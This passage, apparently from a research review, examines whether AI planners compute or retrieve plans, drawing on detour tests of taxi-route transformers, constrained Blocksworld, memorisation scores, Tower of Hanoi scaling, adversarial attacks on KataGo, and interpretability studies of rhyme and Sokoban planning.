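Both groups lost seven tasks, which is 7 per cent of the recognised ones and 5 per cent of the others. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the model's ability doesn't come only from recalling domains, and the totals support them. The main weakness is that the evidence of recognition comes from the model's written reasoning. A resemblance can influence a model even if the model never mentions it, so "unrecognised" means only that the text showed no recognition.

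Within the recognised group, Blocksworld shows how a model could succeed without computing a plan in the sense used here. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved these tasks with the two-line rule, which still works once the model has matched the strings to the familiar actions. In an older PlanBench example that looks similar, GPT-4 used six moves to put an orange block on a red one. Four would have been enough, but it first took the red block off a blue one and put it on the table. This single plan is weak evidence that GPT-4 used the rule, though the rule does produce unnecessary moves of this kind.

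The unrecognised domains are more interesting because the model seems to have had no name to connect them to a known method. It may still have needed little search. According to Corrêa and colleagues, language models do especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as Childsnack and Spanner. A planner can solve many of these tasks by finding one routine and repeating it for each sandwich or nut. Gemini computed its plan if it worked out the routine from the rules it was given, but it used a compiled procedure if it applied a general routine, learned from many other tasks, for collecting things and using them elsewhere.

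Renaming can't distinguish these two possibilities, because a routine that works under one set of names works under all of them. The tester has to change the task so that the usual routine fails, for example by limiting the space on the table.

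## Familiar planning problems with changed rules, routes, sizes or opponents

A tester can disrupt a planner's usual routine by forcing it off its route, adding a rule, enlarging the problem, or introducing an opponent who looks for weaknesses. Researchers have tried all four on AI systems, and many of the systems failed, but it is much harder to show that they failed because they were retrieving plans.

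### A taxi pushed off its route

Outsiders rarely know which plans were in a commercial language model's training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training their own transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, only on taxi rides through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride is a line of text that gives the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, and the model learns to predict the next item.

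They made three sets of rides between real pickup and drop-off points. The first contains 2.9 million shortest routes. The second contains 31 million routes that are shortest when the street lengths are randomly altered to imitate traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks from start to destination. No pair of start and destination appears in both the training and test rides.

On the test pairs, between 96 and 99 per cent of the models' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. This doesn't rule out retrieval, because any stretch of a shortest route is also a shortest route between its two ends. One memorised shortest route across Manhattan therefore includes the shortest routes for hundreds of shorter trips.

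Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal turn, either a random one or, in an adversarial version, the one the model had ranked lowest. The street map stayed the same, but the taxi had to continue from wherever the detour left it. The researchers made sure it could still reach the destination within the 100-step limit.

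| Training routes | Type of detour | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
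| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The results for detours on 1 per cent of turns are the most damaging. The shortest training routes average about 38 turns, so roughly 68 per cent of routes of that length would contain no detour. The model completed 69 per cent. The estimate is rough because routes vary in length, but it suggests that one unplanned turn, which a driver with a map could easily handle, was enough to ruin almost any route.

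*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) helps explain this with a theoretical result: a model that learns from example paths essentially memorises how often each next step follows a given combination of position and destination. It doesn't combine these facts to infer connections the examples never showed. A taxi on a shortest route is never out of the way for its destination, so a model trained on those routes has learned little that applies once a detour puts it in such a position.

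Random walks visit many of these odd places, which probably explains why training on them helped. Training on them also makes the test easier, because a ride with repeated random turns looks much like an ordinary training ride. The random-walk model's 97 per cent is therefore weaker evidence that it computes routes than the same score would be from a model trained only on shortest routes.

Model size is unlikely to explain the difference in robustness. The model trained on altered street lengths had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the model trained on random walks, but it was no more robust than the 89-million-parameter model trained on shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves, while a model trained on championship games failed immediately.

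### A good map and a lost taxi

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They sampled routes between 6,400 pairs of points and added a street whenever a route couldn't be explained without one. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors might produce such a map even if the model had learned the right one, so they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering Manhattan's street map.

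Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and concluded instead that the model has a good map but sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on it. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. When they altered the activity to encode a different intersection next to the destination, the model usually chose the correct turn for that intersection.

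The model loses track of the taxi's position because thousands of intersections share a small part of its internal space. When the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can overpower it, and the model picks a turn that is legal at that other intersection. The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Only 0.1 per cent of positions in ordinary rides are like this, compared with 5.4 per cent in the rides used to draw the map. This may also explain why random errors gave a better map, since mistaking one intersection for another is not a random error.

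To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success under adversarial detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. Their detour test differs from the original, so these figures aren't comparable with the table. Losing track of its position therefore causes some of the model's failures, but over a quarter of the detour rides still failed. Some of these failures may be due to the test, which keeps forcing detours until the taxi has only just enough moves left to reach its destination. This is difficult for a model that learned from wandering routes.

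Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7 per cent of the intersections in the model trained on shortest routes, and the model never succeeded in their detour test. It did have what they call a goal compass, an internal signal for the direction of the destination.

The random-walk model also represents the direction of its goal and uses it to choose among legal turns. Taking a legal street in roughly the right direction is a compiled procedure that handles most detours without comparing routes, so even this robust model may not be computing its route in advance.

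Longer training also seems to help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the same random walks six times instead of once. With random detours on 75 per cent of turns, 85 per cent of its routes were valid, compared with 74 per cent in 2024. When they also trained the model to predict its own next internal state, the figure rose to 95 per cent.

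### One extra sentence in Blocksworld

Detours change the planner's position but not the rules. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) adds a one-sentence constraint to each task description. Its benchmark, CoPE, includes 100 such constraints for Blocksworld and 100 for CoinCollector, a simple game about finding a coin in a house.

In one of their examples, a red block stands on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to swap red and blue. The added sentence can make the task longer, shorter or impossible:

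| Added constraint | Plan |
|---|---|
| None | Unstack red, put it down, pick up blue, stack it on red |
| All three blocks start on the table | Pick up blue, stack it on red |
| All three blocks should end up on the table | Unstack red, put it down |
| Whenever red moves, yellow must move immediately afterwards | Unstack red, put it down, pick up yellow, put it down, pick up blue, stack it on red |
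| No stack may be more than one block high | None exists |

Huang and colleagues report that one-sentence constraints consistently halve performance, which is roughly true of several models they tested. On standard Blocksworld tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode fell from 92 to 48 per cent, and Qwen3-32B from 61 to 28. The strongest model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, fell less, from 98 to 59 per cent, and lost more than half its successes only when the tasks had 50 blocks or disguised names.

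A fall like this is what one would expect of a model that retrieves plans. But Huang and colleagues ran a second version of the test in which the model planned nothing. It only had to translate the task into a formal planning language, and an ordinary planning program then searched for the plan. These are Gemini 3 Flash's success rates without and with the constraints:

| Tasks | Model writes the plan | Model writes a formal description, program plans |
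|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2–15 blocks | 98% → 59% | 97% → 60% |
| Blocksworld, 50 blocks | 97% → 42% | 72% → 29% |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 88% → 25% | 100% → 31% |
| CoinCollector | 93% → 57% | 90% → 52% |

The constraints lowered performance about as much when Gemini only described the task in a formal language and a program did the planning. The program has no stored plans and doesn't overlook a rule in its description, so in those trials, at least, the failures must come from the description Gemini wrote or from the task itself. The simplest explanation for the similar drops is that Gemini often failed to work out what the extra sentence meant for the task, which also spoiled the plans it wrote itself. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model can make mistakes in the formal language that it wouldn't make in a plan. Gemini could even have retrieved the widely available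 standard description of Blocksworld and failed to change it enough.

Impossible tasks also complicate the results, because the prompt asked for a plan that would solve the problem and didn't mention that there might be none. But Gemini passed 76 of the 100 standard Blocksworld tasks when it wrote the formal description without the constraint, then added the constraint and corrected any errors the program reported. At most 24 tasks were therefore impossible to pass. Gemini's own plans failed on 41, so at least 17 of those failures were on tasks that could be passed.

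Huang and colleagues give examples of plans that ignored the new constraint and of plans that broke the original rules. Counting the two separately would be useful, because a plan that would have worked without the new constraint suggests that the model reused an old answer or overlooked the constraint, while a plan that broke the original rules suggests some other problem.

### A score for memorised puzzles

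Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, proposed a measure of how much a model relies on memory. They used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights". B can't be a knight, because then A would be a knight who lied, so A is a knight and B is a knave. If B says "We are of different kinds" instead, the answer is reversed. A model that has memorised the original puzzle might still give the old answer.

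To get the score, testers count how many puzzles the model solves, and how many of those it still solves after a small change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio).

If a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles and still solves 360 of those 900 after the change, its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency ratio is 360/900, or 0.4. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54, the share of the 1,000 puzzles that the model solved only in their original form.

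Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of islanders, then tested them on changed versions. The scores reached about 0.5 for puzzles with eight islanders. Both models are small and from an earlier generation, but the method applies to any model.

Despite its name, the score doesn't measure memorisation alone. A solver that remembers nothing and gets half of all puzzles right, changed or not, would solve half the originals and a quarter of the puzzles in both versions, giving a score of 0.25. Testers therefore need to compare scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones, as Xie and colleagues did. They found generally higher scores on the training puzzles, which is better evidence of memorisation than the score alone.

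The score can also rise while a model gets better at coping with changes. Suppose that early in training the model above had solved 200 puzzles, 50 of them in both versions, for a score of 0.15. When its score reaches 0.54, it solves 360 puzzles in both versions, about seven times as many. Xie and colleagues likewise found that as training went on, their models' scores rose while the share of solved puzzles that they failed after a change went down.

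Other results in the same work show that the models had learned something general. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning, GPT-4o mini solved 52 per cent of new ones, up from almost none. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of that size, so it can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of them. Guessing doesn't explain the result either, because eight islanders can be knights or knaves in 256 ways.

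Accuracy fell furthest, nearly to zero, when Xie and colleagues swapped the roles so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. Llama's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. They suggest that the model kept assuming that knights are truthful. That assumption would be just as likely to cause errors on a new puzzle, so this result is poor evidence that the model had stored answers to particular puzzles. It more closely resembles the effect of the misleading names in Mystery Blocksworld.

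### Old rules under new instructions

How a model was trained may affect whether it adapts to new rules. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, while in reinforcement learning it tries its own answers and is rewarded for those that work. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two methods on tasks with altered rules and altured images. In one task, an arithmetic card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). More reinforcement learning improved models' performance under the new rule, while more fine-tuning improved it under the old rule and worsened it under the new one.

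*Logic-RL* (2025) found a similar difference using the memorisation score. Fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers raised the score quickly but barely improved accuracy on new puzzles. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more, while the score hardly rose and sometimes fell.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reproduced the failures of fine-tuned models and proposed that they occur because every training example used the same fixed prompt. If the instructions never vary, a model can learn to ignore them. The fine-tuned model's ability to follow changed instructions was high at the start of training and then quickly declined. The failures therefore may not show that fine-tuned models in general retrieve plans while other models compute them.

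To check this, the researchers built fake environments that give the model the new rules but score its answers by the old ones. A model that follows the new rules should do badly, while one that ignores them should do well, which would show that it is still playing the old game competently. This test is much more informative than counting failures under the new rules because it shows what the model did instead. But it can't distinguish a model with stored answers from one that searches under the old rules, since both would score well.

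### Revaluation tests for language models

The castle experiments with people compared a change of rewards with a change of paths. Some of the same researchers gave similar tasks to language models in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023). The models read descriptions of connected rooms and their rewards, then had to find routes, sometimes after a reward had moved or a path had changed. Beckmann and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of limits in adaptive planning.

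The eight models, which included GPT-4, did well on some simple layouts but often failed on more complicated ones. They proposed moves between unconnected rooms, took needlessly long routes, or went in circles. The moves between unconnected rooms suggest a wrong or forgotten map at least as much as a stored route. These models predate reasoning models, so their failures are now mainly of historical interest.

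The test also means something different for a language model than for a person, because people had to update what they had learned over many trials, while the models were given both the old and new descriptions as text. A model could fail by mixing up the two descriptions, without having stored any predictions about where each room leads. Comparing the two changes would still be useful with newer models, because a model that handled moved rewards but not equally difficult changes of path would show the pattern expected of stored predictions.

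### Larger puzzles

The easiest way to change a planning problem is to make it bigger, since the rules stay the same and a program can generate the new cases. Results from newer models vary widely. DeepSeek-R1 solved 91 per cent of tasks with up to 15 blocks but 44 per cent of those with 50, while Gemini 3 Flash went only from 98 to 97 per cent. Huang and colleagues cite the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) among the works that cast doubt on whether language models can handle larger problems.

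The Apple researchers tested early reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was good on small puzzles, then collapsed to zero as the puzzles grew. As they approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they could have written more. Giving them the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

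The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the solution for thirteen disks, however well it plans. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised this objection and also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs of people can't cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three, but models were still marked wrong for not solving those puzzles.

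Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi moves, and they did well on a size where they could not write out every move. This shows that ignorance of the method didn't cause the failure to list the moves. It is only weak evidence that the models can plan, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that they could have retrieved.

A later rerun, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported both sides. Models still struggled at around eight disks even when they could write the solution a few moves at a time, so the output limit wasn't the only cause of failure. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, they succeeded with more than a hundred pairs.

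Neither result is much evidence about retrieval, because even a tiny error rate can cause a collapse in success rates on the Tower of Hanoi as disks are added. A solver that used the same correct method throughout and made each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would finish eight disks in 77 per cent of attempts, ten disks in 36 per cent, and thirteen disks almost never.

Success with a hundred pairs in the river-crossing puzzle is equally ambiguous. If the boat holds four, a short repeating pattern of crossings works for any number of pairs. A planner that knows this pattern doesn't need to search, just as a planner that knows the two-line rule for Blocksworld doesn't need to search for any number of blocks.

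### An opponent that looks for mistakes

An adversary makes the range of cases much more demanding because it concentrates on those the planner handles worst. The clearest example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. It has the exact rules, and before each move it searches through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning. It therefore computes its moves, under the definitions used here.

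In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat Go programs himself.

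KataGo's developers and the researchers then tried to fix the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions from the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a network with a different design. Newly trained attackers still won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games respectively.

These results are a counterexample to the idea that a computed plan should survive an adversary. KataGo searches for its moves instead of repeating a stored game, and it can compute exactly how each move changes the board. But it can't search to the end of a long game, so it depends on its network's estimates of unfinished positions. Those estimates are wrong for rings of stones, so the search selects moves that lead to a lost position.

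It is more accurate to say that KataGo computes its moves and has a blind spot than to say that it retrieves them. It is partly true that the network's judgements are retrieved, since they come from training and are applied to new positions. More search reduced the attacker's success, which is consistent with computation partly correcting a bad estimate, but KataGo still lost most games when it searched ten million positions per move. However, nearly all practical planners use a learned or built-in guide to decide where to search, so calling KataGo's moves retrieved for that reason would make almost every planner a retriever.

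### Working out why a planner failed

Failure on a changed task can have several causes, so the tester needs to compare the results expected from each. Some causes can be checked from behaviour alone if the tester records the wrong answer itself, not just that it was wrong.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The answer would have been right before the change | Score it under the old rules as well |
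| Wrong world model | Mistakes even about single moves | Ask what one move leads to, or have a search program plan from the model's description |
| Limited working memory | Good early moves, with more errors in longer plans | Supply the current state after every move |
| Poor evaluation of positions | Legal moves towards a position that turns out badly | Allow more search |
| Faulty test | A reliable solver fails too | Run one on the same tasks with the same limits |

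Researchers should check for a faulty test first, because the check takes little effort and would have removed the impossible river crossings before anyone argued about them. The solver used for the check has to work under the model's limits. If a planning program can print a million moves, that doesn't show that a model restricted to 64,000 tokens could have written out a solution.

The most direct check for retrieval is to score the answer under the old rules, but a planner that overlooked the new rule would also give an old answer. Suppose a model puts three blocks on a table that holds two. If it answers "three" when asked how many blocks the table holds, it probably misread the task. If it states the limit correctly but still puts three blocks down, it is more likely to be reusing an old plan or procedure. The tester can then ask whether that particular move is allowed. If the model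 answers no but keeps making the move, it has the relevant information and isn't using it when it plans.

Telling the model the current state after every move helps to show whether it fails because it loses track of the state or because it doesn't know the rules. In Blocksworld, the tester can list where all the blocks are before asking for the next move, without saying whether the previous move was good. If the model now finishes long tasks that it used to fail, it probably knew the rules but was losing track of the blocks.

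An agent with a wrong map can also plan well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) considers an agent that misses its goal in a grid of squares because it is mistaken about the layout, though its moves may be sensible given what it believes. The researchers therefore decoded the agent's beliefs about the grid from its internal activity and judged its moves against both those beliefs and the real layout.

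Behaviour alone may not reveal why a taxi model fails. A model can make the same illegal turn because it has no map of the street or because it has a good map but encodes the wrong position on it. Beckmann and colleagues could tell these cases apart only because they could read and change the position encoded in the model.

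## Evidence from inside models that plan

Researchers can find activity inside a neural network that represents a later step of a plan, alter it, and check whether the network changes the earlier steps to fit. Similarly, a driver who intends to turn left at the third junction gets into the left lane well before it. If someone could change that intention to a right turn, the driver should move to the right lane instead.

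*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model's representation of a later word must cause it to produce that word (forward planning), and must also cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Predicting later output from a model's activity isn't enough to show planning. The paper gives the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Researchers could probably predict its later numbers from its activity, although the task needs no planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin before it writes "is", but it would probably write "is" whatever the capital was, so this meets only the first condition.

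### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have chosen the rhyme first and written the line to end on it.

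Researchers trained a second network to imitate much of Claude's processing using 30 million features. These are units that often respond to a single recognisable concept. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

The researchers then altered Claude's internal activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line changed well before its last word, losing the "like" that had introduced the rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues traced "like" back to the rabbit features, which had activated features for making comparisons.

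The researchers could also insert a word that wasn't already among Claude's candidates. They injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", injecting "green" produced "And all the world is wet and green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In the carrot couplet, they tried a similar change at each position, and it worked only at the line break.

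This is strong evidence that Claude planned these lines, but the 70 per cent figure covers only the last words, and the evidence that the rest of the line adapted comes from individual examples. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the 30 million features may not include some of the words it planned.

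### Two criteria, and a model that improvises

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this experiment into a general test with two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding.** A feature that is active early on must point to a word the model will write later. The researchers convert the feature into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, and the later word must be near the top.
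- **Precursor influence.** The researchers suppress the feature at the early position and let the model continue. The next word must change, at least one word between it and the later word must change, and the later word must disappear.

A model is planning if a feature meets both criteria, and improvising if the feature affects the later word only right before the model writes it.

In one programming task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the 1 means the second element because Python counts from 0. A feature for "1" was active as early as the word "sorted". When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket after "marks" instead of adding a comma, and the program failed.

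Nainani and colleagues ran the test on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using 60 programming tasks that it could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and couldn't label the other 36. In some of these, the later word was already in the prompt, or suppressing a feature produced nonsense. Given the carrot couplet, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. Gemma and Claude both produced a rhyme, so the finished couplets wouldn't have shown that only one of them had planned it.

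An earlier version of Gemma, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If all the tasks were equally hard, its six failures would all fall among the planned tasks only about 1.3 per cent of the time. It often planned, but sometimes towards a wrong answer. In a task about tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20, ...), it had a feature for the "2" in the correct formula, *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, and another for a minus sign that led it to write 1 + 2(*n* − 1). Suppressing the minus-sign feature made it write the correct formula.

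The criteria may be too easy to meet. In the instruction-trained model, Nainani and colleagues traced the plan to write that "2" back to the first layer at the word "find". Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activity at "find" can't depend on later words. If the task said to find the tetrahedral number, the model hadn't yet processed the words specifying which number to find. Suppressing the feature may have disrupted the formula without removing a plan.

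### Rhymes in other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, claim that hidden planning is universal in language models, even those with only a billion parameters. They tested 23 open models on couplets. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activity at the end of many first lines with each rhyme, then added the difference between the two averages to its activity on a new line. To check whether the middle of the second line also led up to the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model filled in the intended rhyme more often than chance.

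Most of these models changed their rhyme only when the researchers altered activity at the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence of planning than Claude's response at the line break, because making a model's activity for "pain" resemble its activity for "sick" is much like giving it a different word to rhyme with. A model that looked back for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line would change its rhyme too. The added activity might also carry some of the words' meaning, which could change the middle of the line even if the model had no plan.

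In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. They then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts, while the Qwen and Llama models almost never did. Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't rely on it, so a researcher who only read their activity could have wrongly concluded that they were planning.

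Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) initially reported a planning site in Gemma 2 2B, the small model that Nainani and colleagues had tested, but a later version corrects this. Changing the rhyme worked only at the position just before the model wrote the rhyming word and had no effect at the line break, as one would expect if the model improvises its rhymes.

Hanna and Ameisen found both planning and a lack of it in Qwen-3 14B. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model writes "an" because it already represents "accountant". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features in smaller models that had wrongly chosen "a" made "an" more likely. But in couplets, Qwen-3 14B usually did not look back for the rhyme until near the end of the line. Changing its rhyme features often changed the last word,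 but the new middle of the line suited the new rhyme no better than the old middle did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with tasks common in their training. Evidence of planning in one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of planning in another.

### An agent that plans its route

Choosing one word in advance takes very little planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network on something closer to a standard planning task, the game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned through trial and reward, and its design included no explicit world model.

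Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read two predictions about each square from the network's activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes over several rounds of processing, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It sometimes dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one.

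To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short route. They added the signal for "never" to squares on the short route and the signal for the right direction at the start of the long one. The network had to work out the rest of the long route itself. For comparison, they also added random signals of similar strength. These are the percentages of levels in which the network solved the puzzle by the long route:

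| Layer altered | Player's route: real signals | Player's route: random signals | Box's route: real signals | Box's route: random signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results for random signals varied widely, but the real signals did better in every layer. This is better evidence of planning than most of the rhyme experiments provide, because the researchers set only the start of a many-step route and the network completed the rest.

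Bush and colleagues also made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of processing. During these rounds, the routes they could read from the network's activity became better predictions of what the player later did. Among versions of the network saved during training, those with more readable routes tended to solve more additional levels when given extra time to think. The readability of the routes and the benefit from extra time could both have increased simply because the network was getting better at the game. However, a system that only looked up a finished plan would gain little from more time.

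Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network planning in levels unlike those it was trained on, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appear and disappear. These examples show that its planning can extend to new situations, but not how often it succeeds in them.

### Remembering a future step

A system can represent a later step and use it to choose earlier ones even if it retrieved the whole sequence from memory. Gemma's sorting instruction may be an example, since `key=lambda x: x[1]` is a stock phrase in Python. If Gemma had memorised the phrase, "sorted" could have activated a representation of the final "1", and suppressing that representation could have stopped the phrase at the comma. The feature would then have met both criteria without Gemma computing a plan.

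Claude's line about the wet, green world is harder to explain this way. It follows from the rain in the first line and leads to a word the researchers chose, so Claude probably had not stored it as an answer to that line. Claude may still have assembled it from familiar phrases, as in Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval.

Computation can include retrieved steps. When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses features that Lindsey and colleagues call lookup tables. One stores the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Claude combines this with a rough estimate of the total to get 95. Similarly, it could retrieve "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it" and still compute how to reach that word. To decide whether a plan was computed, researchers need to know whether the system had stored the whole sequence or worked out how to combine its parts.

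### When internal and behavioural evidence disagree

Ideally, researchers would read a system's plan and test how well the same system performs on unfamiliar cases, but no study from 2026 appears to have done both. Beckmann and colleagues came closest with their taxi model, but the signals they found didn't include a planned route.

A system can have an internal plan and still fail when the task changes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network that failed a level on a 40 × 40 grid because its internal plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers changed the network's learned weights so the plan could extend further, the network solved the level. This is only one level, but it shows how the behavioural test can misclassify a limited planner as a retriever, as it would with KataGo.

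Researchers could distinguish these cases by reading the system's internal plan after changing the task. If a wall blocks the old route but the plan still runs through it, the system may have retrieved the plan or failed to detect the wall. If the plan goes around the wall but fades before it reaches the target, the system has computed a new route and run out of capacity.

A system might also cope well with changes even though researchers find no plan inside it, because it may not need one. A system using the two-line rule for Blocksworld can put every block on the table without representing which block it will stack last. Gemma-2-2B's improvised couplet shows that a model can meet a distant requirement without planning for it, at least in a short line.

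Researchers may also miss a plan that is there. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the model's processing. Failing to find a plan is therefore weak evidence that none exists, unless the same method has reliably found plans in similar tasks.

A reasoning model might also write out its plan before giving its answer. It could then consult that text at each step instead of holding the whole plan in its internal activity. Researchers who look for the whole plan there before the model starts the answer might not find it, even though the model computed the plan.

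## Environments and deployments that models had not met in training

A network that can plan in Sokoban may be unable to plan in a game it has never played. To test whether a model can pursue goals outside its training, a tester must first define what counts as outside, because nearly every task resembles something in a large model's training data.

### What "never seen" can mean

The mildest novelty is a new instance of a familiar problem, such as a Blocksworld tower that appears in no training text. New rules, such as a limit on table space, are harder. A new kind of task, in which nobody explains what the moves do or what counts as winning, is harder still, because the model has to learn both before it can plan.

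Even a new kind of task has familiar parts. Someone who has played draughts but never chess already knows about taking turns and capturing pieces. Anyone who claims that a model has "never seen" a task therefore needs to specify which parts are new.

Outsiders usually can't check whether a task was new to a model, because AI companies rarely publish their training data. Even with the data, searching for the exact task wouldn't show whether the model had trained on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, describes how a developer could ask a model to invent puzzles like those in a test, check its solutions automatically, and train on the correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, only the details of a hidden test puzzle would be new to the model.

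The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. In these tests, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids and infers the rule that turns one into the other. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as numbers, and its instructions didn't name the test or say which colour each number stood for. But in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the tests do. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles, though not that it had stored the answers to the hidden ones.

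Vafa and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own taxi models. With a commercial model, a tester can instead write new tasks and keep them hidden, or choose problems that nobody has solved.

### Games without instructions

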